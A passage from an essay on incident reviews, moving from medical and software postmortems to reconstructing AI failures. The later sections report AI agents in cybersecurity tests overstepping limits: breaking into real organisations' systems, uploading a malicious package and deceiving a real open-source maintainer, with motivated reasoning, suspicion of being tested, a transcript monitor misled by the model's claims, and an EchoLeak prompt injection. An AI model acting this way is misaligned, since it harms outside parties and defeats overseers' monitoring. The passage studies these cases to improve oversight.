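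*ICU-RESUS*, a later and larger trial of a similar approach, combined structured debriefs with short bedside practice on a manikin in 18 American children's intensive care units from 2016 to 2021. *Identification of post-cardiac arrest blood pressure thresholds associated with outcomes in children* reports that the trial randomised whole units and that its main outcome was survival with a good neurological result. The trial's main report, published in 2022, found no significant difference in that outcome. The trial can't separate the effect of the debriefs from that of the manikin practice, but its result makes an effect as large as the one in Philadelphia look unlikely.

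Nabecker, Cortegiani and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which issues international treatment recommendations. Their review, *Debriefing of clinical resuscitation performance*, found ten studies that met its criteria. None was randomised, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Six studies measured survival to hospital discharge. Four of those found no effect, and the other two showed no clear improvement.

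One of the ten points towards harm. Couper's team compared British hospitals and separated "hot" debriefings, held straight after the arrest, from "cold" ones held later. In hospitals that held cold debriefings, patients' odds of surviving with a good neurological outcome were about 31% lower, and the estimate's range excluded zero effect. Meetings about past arrests seem unlikely to cause that much damage, and hospitals with poor results may be more inclined to set up formal debriefings. The same doubt applies to favourable comparisons between hospitals. Nabecker and colleagues overlook Couper's finding when they write that debriefing had either no effect or a good one.

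They suggest debriefing anyway, in hospitals with the resources for it, because they found no reports of harm to staff and judged that the benefits outweigh any drawbacks. ILCOR's *EIT 2025 Supplementary Table S1* (2025) extends the suggestion to all settings, still as a weak recommendation, and calls for randomised trials. This seems reasonable because debriefing is inexpensive and probably improves technique, although nobody has shown that it saves lives.

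### When crews learn separately

Fire and emergency services hold many after-action reviews, but QIC-WD notes that researchers have studied them less there than in the military or healthcare. Aviation has more evidence, but airlines and air forces usually teach debriefing as part of crew resource management, a broader programme that trains crews to use all available people, information and equipment to fly safely. Allen and colleagues cite studies in which crews with this training coordinated better and performed better on missions. As with the early Army exercises, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the debriefs.

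Fire crews often talk informally after a call, usually when their leader decides to, and write little down. Allen and colleagues contrast this with the "post-fall huddle" that some hospitals hold after a patient falls, in which staff fill in a form about the causes and share it with others in the organisation. Writing a report after every call would be a heavy burden for fire crews, whose work ranges from house fires to car crashes and medical emergencies. An informal talk may be better for the crew itself, but people at other stations will probably never hear about it.

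Suppose a fire crew finds that a hose coupling jams in freezing weather, discusses the problem and starts carrying a spare. The next winter, a crew across the city has the same fault, holds an equally good debrief and buys its own spare. Both crews have improved, and an experiment on either would show a positive effect. But the fire department has had the same failure twice, and the failures will continue until someone replaces the couplings.

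For this reason, a lesson that recurs in report after report can be a sign that an agency isn't acting on its reviews. This is a rough measure, because a lesson as vague as "communication should improve" fits almost any emergency. It may recur even when each breakdown had a different cause and the agency fixed the earlier ones. Recurrence is much better evidence when the lesson is specific, such as that a coupling jams below freezing. Even then, the agency may have understood the problem but lacked the money to fix it.

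### Software postmortems

Google provides an unusually detailed example of a recurring failure. The company was retiring a rack of servers at one of the smaller sites that handle traffic close to users. The automated process wiped the disks but failed at a later step, so engineers ran it again. By then the list of machines to retire was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as meaning every machine. Within minutes it had wiped the disks at all of these smaller sites worldwide. Google's main data centres took over the traffic, so users noticed at most a slight delay, but engineers needed two days to reinstall the machines.

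They then spent several weeks auditing the automation and adding safety checks. Three years later, a similar incident took some of these sites out of service and again slowed users' connections. According to Google, the action items from the first postmortem greatly reduced how far and how fast the second incident spread.

The fixes plausibly helped, since checks of this kind are designed to limit how much one faulty command can do. But Google gives no figures for the second incident, and the account comes from a chapter that recommends postmortems. The three-year gap is also weak evidence, because outages this rare can easily be that far apart by chance. Google also writes that a good postmortem culture leads to fewer outages over time, but gives no comparison to support this.

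An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, describes a study of how engineers use postmortem documents. The researcher watched 12 engineers from three teams at one company for three months. Operations staff used the documents to look for trends and update their instructions, developers used them to find causes and plan new work, and security engineers used them to decide which threats to deal with first. The documents helped people in all three teams correct their understanding of how the company's systems fitted together.

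In one case, a security engineer disabled some options in software that teams across the company used. Days later, another team released an update that relied on that software, and the release caused an outage. The review found that the security team had no record of who was using which version. The company began tracking versions, and the security team started asking colleagues who were still on old ones what was stopping them from upgrading. These were sensible changes that a quick repair would probably have missed. The case shows how postmortems can be useful, but the research did not measure whether outages became rarer, so how much postmortems improve reliability remains unknown from this work.

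Counting repeat outages would be a more direct test, but the count would be hard to interpret. Teams at the company in the *ACM Queue* article could choose not to make a fix if they thought a few short outages would cost less than the work to prevent them, so a review may have worked as intended even if the outage recurs. Systems also grow and change, and a company may have more outages this year because it runs more software.

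Some blogs quote completion rates for companies' postmortem action items, often without a source. These rates are of little use unless readers know whose action items were counted and over what period.

A better test would record how much damage each outage did as well as how often outages happened. A simple tally of repeats would count Google's second incident as a failure, even if it was a partial success because it affected far fewer machines. The same presumably applies to AI. If a model left a drug out of 5,000 discharge letters the first time, and out of only 40 the second time before an automatic check caught the error, a count of incidents would show no improvement.

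## Finding and choosing the cases

Codman's cards covered every patient, so they recorded bad results even if a surgeon forgot to mention them. Most hospital conferences since then have relied on doctors to put cases forward. Several hospitals have checked which cases this misses by comparing those presented at the conference with those found in a systematic search of patients' records. At three American hospitals, most of the cases found in the search had never been presented at the conference.

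### What hospital conferences miss

The usual benchmark is the American College of Surgeons' National Surgical Quality Improvement Program, a registry for which trained reviewers read the records of a sample of operations and count complications by fixed definitions. In *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths*, Hutter, Rowell and colleagues (2006) compared the registry's results for one general surgery division with a year of the division's own conferences. Surgeons had reported complications in 6.4% of patients, while the registry's nurse found them in 28.9%. The death rate was 0.9% in the conference figures and 1.9% in the registry.

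The conference had covered 14 of the 28 deaths in the nurse's sample. The Hospitalist's *Deaths, Complications Missed in Meetings*, a news report on the study, explains the other 14. Six patients died of their underlying disease, one had incomplete data, and seven died after moving to a medical ward or leaving hospital, when the surgeons were no longer looking after them. AI developers have a similar problem, since a lab may have a record of every discharge letter its model drafts but never learn that a patient later had a stroke.

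Miller, Filson and colleagues, in *Comparing performance of Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, found an even larger gap in a urology department in Michigan. The registry identified 347 complications in 2004, but surgeons had reported only 47 of them (14%) to the conference. The odds of reporting were about 11 times higher for circulatory complications than for urinary ones, although with so few reported cases the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 54. Urologists may regard urinary complications, the ones closest to their own work, as routine and so report them less often.

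Departments may not realise how many cases they miss. In the *National survey of surgical morbidity and mortality conferences* (2006), 74% of departments said they discussed every death and 50% said they discussed every complication. Some may have been right. *Morbidity and mortality conferences in general surgery*, a review, describes one department whose conference and registry reported similar shares of major and minor complications, and a children's surgical service whose conference and registry did not differ on deaths.

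Registries have gaps too, because they sample operations and leave out patients who never had surgery. Gurien, Ra and colleagues (2016), in *National Surgical Quality Improvement Program integration with Morbidity and Mortality conference*, found 68 patients who appeared in both systems in 2012. They made up 27% of the registry's patients and 43% of the conference's, which implies about 340 different patients in all. If the two systems found patients independently, the registry presumably included about 43% of everyone harmed, the same share as of the conference's patients. That puts the total near 590, with about 250 patients in neither system. The assumption of independence is doubtful here, but the same calculation can test any pair of searches.

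David Flum, a surgeon who responded to Hutter's results at a conference, pointed out that these meetings were never meant to count complications and that some deaths hold no lesson. In some of the Boston cases, for example, surgeons had opened the abdomen and found cancer throughout it. It is reasonable to leave cases out, since no weekly meeting could discuss 29% of a division's patients. But a department that sees only the cases its surgeons chose to report can't tell which problems are common.

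### Near misses

Near misses reach conferences even less often. *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences* (François, Prate and colleagues, 2016) covers 59 conferences at three French university hospitals. Of the 766 cases presented, 352 were deaths, 405 were complications and only nine, about 1%, were near misses, although near misses are generally much more common than events that cause harm.

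Near misses are easy to overlook because the patient is fine and the medical record may show nothing unusual. A registry reviewer would find nothing, so the hospital depends on someone reporting the event. Some hospitals have tried to make reporting easier. AHRQ PSNet's *Development of an online morbidity, mortality, and near-miss reporting system* (2014) describes a website where surgeons could enter all three kinds of event, but notes that it is hard to get doctors to use such systems.

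AI near misses may be easier to collect. When a pharmacist adds a missing blood thinner to an AI-drafted discharge letter, the computer can keep both versions. The hospital could list every letter in which someone added a drug, changed a dose or deleted a false statement, without asking anyone to fill in a form. Many of these edits would be matters of style or judgment, so somebody would still have to sort them. The list would also leave out errors the pharmacist missed, which are more dangerous.

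### Reports, triggers and searches

Voluntary reporting is the most common way to find cases. Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues (2015), in *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies*, surveyed American training programmes on how they found cases. Of those that answered, 85% used emails from staff and 79% used the hospital's reporting system. Only 64% routinely reviewed deaths in the emergency department, and 41% reviewed deaths after admission. People can report problems that nobody thought to look for, but they report only what they notice and are willing to discuss. *Pediatric Surgeon Perceptions of Participation in External Patient Safety Programs* gives fear of ridicule and lawsuits as reasons surgeons may hold cases back.

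With an automatic trigger, the person involved doesn't decide whether a case is reviewed. *Morbidity and Mortality Conference for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (2017) describes ten years of a conference on procedures to open blocked heart arteries. Laboratory staff recorded certain events as they happened, such as an electric shock to correct the heart's rhythm, and any such event led to a review of the case. The triggers selected 157 of 11,786 procedures (1.3%). These patients were sicker to begin with and more likely to die within 30 days, and only a minority of the triggering events came from questionable decisions by doctors. Triggers like these favour difficult cases, and a mistake in an easy procedure may not set off any of them.

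A systematic search, such as the registry's, is less affected by embarrassment and forgetfulness. But it takes skilled reviewers a lot of time and can find only what the records contain and the search terms cover. Because each method has different gaps, hospitals do better to combine them. A study summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Surgeon reported complications vs AHRQ Patient Safety Indicators* reached this conclusion after comparing surgeons' reports with a search of administrative data. At another centre, software added cases from quality databases and electronic health records. These made up 31% of the cases presented, and the conference would otherwise have missed all of them.

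Companies that run AI services rely heavily on people to notice failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) found that people detected 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest. False alarms were also more common for generative AI (11.0% compared with 3.8%). A likely reason is that monitors can detect an unresponsive server more easily than a fluent wrong answer, which looks much like a right one.

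These figures mostly describe ordinary service problems. About half of the generative AI incidents involved poor performance, such as slow responses, and only 14.5% involved invalid output from the model. The figures also leave out every incident that neither people nor monitors noticed. A patient whose letter omits a drug may not know that anything is wrong. Sidhu and colleagues warn that labs and deployers may also be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people.

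### Anthropic's search of its test records

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

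The earliest of the three dated from April, but staff found all of them within about a day of starting to look. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed anything, so waiting for outsiders to complain would have failed, at least up to that point. Before the search, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts (records of a model's inputs, reasoning text, tool use and outputs), according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

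Random sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. If six runs in 141,006 contain an incident, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.042, or about 4%

Anthropic would have had to sample about 15,400 runs for a 50% chance of finding one with an incident, and about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Finding one would not have revealed the others. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and a sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 0.7% chance of including that run.

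A targeted search is far more efficient, but it can miss cases if it covers the wrong transcripts. In September Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Staff had found the set in August while gathering material for an outside investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

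Finding all four again is a good sign, by the overlap reasoning above. But both searches looked for models reaching the internet, so both could have missed a serious failure of another kind. It also matters which runs an organisation counts. US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. Without those details, outsiders can't apply the rate of six in 141,006 to other models or tests.

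Automatic monitors might have caught the incidents sooner, though not reliably. Anthropic tested one that reviews transcripts afterward, and it flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions in the malicious package case. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, also an AI model, treated this as true. When testers removed Claude's reasoning text, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

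People also have to act on the flags. Suppose a monitor caught all six of the original runs and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. Staff would have to review about 1,400 false alarms, more than 200 for every real case, and could easily start dismissing them by habit. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings about flawed training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

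### A selection rule for large volumes

A lab or deployer with thousands of possible cases needs a rule for choosing the few that people will discuss. Some laws require companies to report certain serious incidents, but those requirements leave out most of the events worth learning from. A reasonable rule would draw cases from four sources. The table applies this rule to a group of hospitals whose AI system drafts 30,000 discharge letters a month.

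| Source of cases | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity triggers** | Every letter with an error that preceded a death, a stroke or an emergency readmission | One heart unit used triggers for ten years, with no comparison group |
| **Near misses** | Dangerous errors that a pharmacist corrected | Very little, since conferences seldom discuss them |
| **Random sample** | 300 letters a month, which a pharmacist checks against the patient's records | Good evidence that systematic checks find what voluntary reports miss; none here that they prevent harm |
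| **Clusters of small failures** | Twenty omissions of the same drug, reviewed as one case | Suggestive results from the French conferences |

No study appears to have tested the four together, in hospitals or in AI, so the argument for combining them is an inference from the different cases each one misses.

The random sample is for measuring common failures. Suppose the pharmacist finds a missing drug in six of the 300 letters, or 2%. That suggests about 600 such letters a month, although the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be between about 200 and 1,300. If staff had reported only 30, the group would know that voluntary reports covered a small fraction of the errors. Even if the sample contained no errors, up to 1% of letters, or 300 a month, could still be faulty.

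Clusters matter because a failure that is too minor to discuss on its own can do a lot of harm when it recurs. François and colleagues scored conferences on how many improvement projects they produced and how well staff planned, completed and evaluated them. Nine of the 31 higher-scoring conferences grouped their cases by theme, compared with one of the other 28. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and departments that organise themed meetings may simply be better run.

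Severe cases could easily fill every meeting, so it makes sense to reserve some time for cases from the other three sources. The organisation should also set its rule for choosing cases before it knows which ones will come up. In 40% of the programmes Aaronson and colleagues surveyed, the senior doctor supervising the conference chose the cases, and in another 40% that doctor chose them with the presenting resident. An AI team with the same freedom could favour technically interesting failures over embarrassing ones.

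Staff will need to add triggers regularly, because nobody can foresee every way a model might fail. When a report or a random check reveals a serious failure that set off no trigger, they can write a new trigger and run it over the old records as well. Anthropic's search was similar, except that a failure at another company prompted it.

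## Reconstructing what an AI system did and why

Once a team has chosen a case, it has to find out what happened. At a hospital conference, the surgeon can describe what she saw and thought during the operation. Reviewers can question an AI model too, but its answer is new text that may have little to do with why it acted. Unlike hospitals, though, they can run replays, in which they put the same model back in the same situation many times, change one detail and see whether the failure still occurs.

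Reviewers first preserve the records and hold the model version and settings fixed, because replaying the failure requires the original inputs and model. They then build a timeline, list possible causes, test them by replay and write down what remains uncertain.

### Preserving the records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the necessary records into three groups:

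- **Activity logs** hold everything that went into and came out of the system, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any documents or web pages, the model's reasoning text and its actions.
- **System documentation and access** covers the exact model version, its settings, a log of recent changes and a way to run the same version again.
- **Tool information** covers the programs and accounts the agent could use, what state they were in and any errors they returned.

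Besides the model, an agent includes ordinary code, known as scaffolding, which assembles the model's inputs and passes its outputs to tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend logging each component separately, because a fault in the scaffolding can look like a mistake by the model.

Many of these records are soon deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing in normal circumstances. If a patient has a stroke six weeks after going home with a faulty discharge letter, a 30-day log of how the model wrote the letter will already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or would be more severe, which would presumably include discharge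 letters. A hospital could also keep its own copies, and it should stop any automatic deletion as soon as it hears of a possible case.

A lab may also have updated or withdrawn the model by the time the review starts, so reviewers should record the exact version, the temperature (a setting for how much randomness goes into each word choice) and, if available, the random seed that determined those choices.

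### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods for investigating human error in aviation to list the possible causes of an AI failure. Their categories are system factors, which are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next; contextual factors, which are conditions of the particular task; and cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. Cognitive errors usually result from the other two. The term "cognitive error" does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

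| | What it includes | Records that help test it | Possible cause of a missing blood thinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System factors** | Training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt, scaffolding | System prompt, change logs, scaffolding logs | The scaffolding cuts off the list of medicines after 20 entries |
| **Contextual factors** | The task, the tools, the available information | User's request, documents supplied, tool versions and errors | The patient database returned an incomplete list |
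| **Cognitive errors** | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Reasoning text, responses and actions | The model took "on hold" to mean that the patient had stopped the drug |

Reasoning text, responses and actions help with all three types of factor. The boundaries between them are loose, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting a factor wherever it best helps people find a fix.

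Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Without the records, they could tell from public information that the scaffolding had not filtered the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Teaching the model to recognise such text would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

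### Working through a missing drug

Suppose the hospital's system is an agent that fetches a patient's medicines from a database and drafts the discharge letter. One letter omits a blood thinner. The logs give this timeline:

1. At 10:02 the agent requests the list of medicines.
2. The database returns 23 entries. The blood thinner is among them, marked "on hold" because the surgeon paused it for an operation.
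3. The scaffolding passes all 23 entries to the model.
4. At 10:03 the model drafts a letter listing 22 medicines.
5. At 10:40 a doctor signs it.

The timeline rules out an incomplete list and a fault in the scaffolding. If the hospital had logged only the database's reply and the finished letter, reviewers could not have told whether the model ignored the entry or never received it.

Three suspects remain: the label "on hold", the length of the list, and the system prompt, which asks for "current medicines". The reviewers replay the case 40 times as it was and 40 times with each change. These invented results show how the comparison works:

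| What the reviewers changed | Letters that omit the drug |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 of 40 |
| "On hold" becomes "paused for surgery, restart at home" | 2 of 40 |
| The list has 8 medicines instead of 23 | 25 of 40 |
| The prompt asks for "all medicines, including paused ones" | 3 of 40 |

The length of the list makes no noticeable difference. Changing either the label or the prompt removes most of the failures, so calling just one of them the root cause would be misleading. The omission depends on an ambiguous label combined with a narrow instruction, and the hospital can change both without the lab's help. One replay is not enough to investigate the failure, because the letter was correct in 14 of the 40 unchanged runs (first row). A reviewer who tried it once would have had about a one in three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

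The framework has no obvious place for the doctor who signed the letter without noticing the error. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite has separate levels for supervision and the organisation. Reviewers of a hospital's AI failures would benefit from adding both.

### Three faults at once

In August 2025 users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three separate faults that overlapped in time.

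| Began | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **5 August** | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | At first 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, but 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
| **25 August** | Engineers misconfigured some servers | Occasional stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese in an English answer |
| **25–26 August** | New code for choosing the next word set off a hidden bug in a compiler, which translates programs for the chip | Poor word choices, confirmed in Claude Haiku 3.5 |

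The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Overlapping faults also make a correct explanation look wrong, because complaints about the others continue after one is fixed. The first fault spread after 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they distributed traffic among servers. Complaints jumped that day, but the team did not at first connect the jump with the change. A timeline that listed every change, however routine, beside the number of complaints might have helped.

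The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which unrelated operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic's standard tests had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The company's privacy rules also restricted when engineers could read users' conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. This protected customers but kept engineers from seeing many of the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic said it would run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service and build tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. A deployer often has easier access to such examples. A hospital, for instance, already holds its own letters and could send the lab a few with the patients'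 details removed.

None of the three faults fits neatly into Ezell and colleagues' four groups of system factors, which leave out the servers and compilers used to run the model. They say the groups are not exhaustive, and this case is a good reason to treat the framework as a source of ideas rather than a checklist.

Faults in training can be even harder to separate. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Testing the changes one at a time could miss a combined effect.

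### The UK institute's first explanation

In July 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity test tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving the person who maintained it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was running the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, gives its first explanation of the incident.

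A security alert on 28 July led staff to the run. Within an hour they had stopped every run of the test and isolated the machines. Over the following days they reviewed all 122 runs, which covered seven models, using automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

UK AISI attributed the behaviour to several conditions. The agent was persistent and the task was hard. Staff had allowed internet access and had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. They also had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people or to limit how it used the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to wrongly conclude that it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed.

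The 122 runs allowed a rough check on that last cause. In some of them, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still behaved the same way, so the mistake does not fully explain the behavior. The check is only rough because the runs were not varied deliberately and may have differed in other ways too.

The hardest question was whether the agent acted as it did because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. UK AISI said in August that its evidence was mixed and that it could not be certain. In excerpts from its reasoning text, the agent wrote that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably real, yet it seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

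Anthropic had been less cautious about the incidents it found in its own tests that summer. On 30 July it reported that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's statements alone. It had wanted to publish quickly, and reviewers with a deadline of a few days will face the same pressure.

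### Testing the explanation by replay

If the agent attacked only because it thought the maintainer was a simulated character, evidence that the maintainer was real should stop it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026).

When an agent's transcript becomes too long for the model to process, the software condenses it into a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary for the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, with 25 runs of Mythos 5 at each. Another AI model simulated the replies from websites and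 tools, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate runs, they interrupted Mythos 5 to ask whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 changed its answers, saying more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside the task. But it still continued in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Continuing in 25 out of 25 runs implies a true rate of at least 86% or so, so the clarifications are very unlikely to have had a large effect on its behaviour. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 31%).

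A mistaken belief about the maintainer is therefore not enough to explain the attack. Facts about the maintainer had no effect, but an explicit prohibition had a large one, which supports the August report's point about missing instructions.

The researchers then examined Mythos 5's justifications and compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. They found no invalid arguments for thinking the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion depends partly on whether it lets the task continue.

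One-sided mistakes alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that knows it is in an exercise might reasonably start by assuming that everything is staged, and would then make most of its mistakes in that direction. But less capable Anthropic models in the same situation made fewer invalid arguments, and neither the setting nor a lack of ability can explain that difference.

To find out whether the behaviour was specific to one test, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Each of the other six did so in 8% or less. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts, so these figures apply to agents that are already stuck.

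### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day in October. It counts nine runs, out of the institute's 43 with Mythos 5, in which the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. This matches the institute's figures. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic and the institute had shared findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

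XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement about why newer Claude models behave better. Their training may have improved, or they may more often recognise that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that this recognition had risen substantially, and they were not confident that training explained the improvement. Anthropic's September study found some evidence for the training explanation, since adding exercises designed to improve the model's conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Both explanations may be partly right.

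That study used similar replays for the malicious package incident, which also involved Mythos 5. As in the institute's work, hints that the target was real did not significantly change the model's behavior. But when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

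This seems to conflict with the institute's finding that Mythos 5 continued despite 16 clarifications, but the position of the information may explain the difference. The institute put its clarifications in a summary and then let the agent work for up to 50 turns, while Anthropic put its line directly before the model's next step. In another experiment, Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder came directly before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. For deployers, this suggests repeating an important limit during a long task as well as stating it at the start.

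Both teams also looked for causes in training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose conclusions help them finish tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they had no training records. Anthropic had the records and found no single root cause. It saw biased reasoning during training, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which is some evidence against Järviniemi and colleagues' suggestion. The bias could still have come from an earlier stage.

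### What replay cannot settle

An AI system's outputs vary from run to run, and an incident is only one run. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the transcript, the model went on attacking in most runs, so stopping the first time may have been luck rather than good judgment.

Rare failures take many replays to reproduce. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, it takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Replays that start in the middle of a transcript keep all of the agent's earlier actions, so they can show what would have stopped the agent at that point, but not what led it there.

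Models may also notice that a replay is artificial. In 89% of its runs through the invented scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' replies were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. A model that believes its targets are simulated may behave worse than it would in reality, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked about the test's purpose, it identified that purpose in 45% of its answers.

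This problem should be much smaller for simple tasks. To replay the writing of a discharge letter, the hospital can give the model exactly the text it received the first time, so the model has nothing artificial to notice. Replaying 20 hours of an agent's web browsing requires a simulated environment, which the agent could recognize as artificial.

The third difficulty is that a model's stated reasoning may not be what caused its action. In the package incident, Anthropic added evidence that the target was real just before the model settled on its plan. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on in about 45% of runs either way. Its answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question came as a private note. Järviniemi and colleagues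 found that the wording of the question matters too. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked despite saying that a real person would be harmed. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output was weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state, but such tools can produce false descriptions. The company still trusts reasoning text and answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This preference is surprising after the July mistake, though it also reflects how sensitive replays are to small design choices.

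Both teams relied on AI models to classify thousands of outputs, and the institute used one of the models it was testing. When reviewers compare two versions of a replay, a classification error probably affects both, so differences between versions are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

Reviewers can allow for much of this by separating facts, replay findings and hypotheses when they write up a case. "The model wrote that the maintainer was simulated" is a fact anyone can check in the transcript. "Clarifying that the maintainer was real did not stop it" is a finding from replay, and readers need the number of runs to judge it. "Training rewarded it for finishing tasks" is a hypothesis. A later team with better records can then correct one of these without throwing out the others.

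Some decisions don't have to wait until the cause is settled. UK AISI announced tighter internet controls and live monitoring in August, more than two months before its replay results. Those measures make sense no matter what the agent thought the maintainer was. Retraining the model depends much more on getting the explanation right.

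## Running the discussion: facilitator, structure and blame

A review team with a timeline and some replay results knows a good deal about what the model did, but it still has to find out in the meeting why someone wrote an ambiguous instruction, why the tests missed its effect and why a manager approved the release. How frankly participants answer depends on who asks, how the questions are worded and what they expect to happen to them afterwards. Experiments on debriefs offer some guidance on leadership and structure, but most of the evidence on blame comes from surveys.

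### Facilitators, structure and recordings

The 2013 meta-analysis of debriefs compared the average effect (d) between samples whose participants debriefed in different ways. The number of samples is in brackets.

| How people held the debrief | All samples | Without the three extreme samples |
|---|---|---|
| **With a facilitator** | 0.75 (34) | 0.53 (31) |
| **Without a facilitator** | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (2) |
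| **Highly structured** | 0.69 (13) | 0.56 (11) |
| **Moderately structured** | 0.54 (18) | 0.54 (18) |
| **Unstructured** | 0.32 (1) | 0.32 (1) |
| **With video or other electronic aids** | 0.66 (33) | 0.53 (31) |
| **Without such aids** | 0.62 (6) | 0.62 (6) |
| **Team discussed its teamwork, researchers scored the team** | 1.20 (10) | 0.55 (8) |
| **Team discussed its teamwork, researchers scored individuals** | 0.41 (6) | 0.41 (6) |

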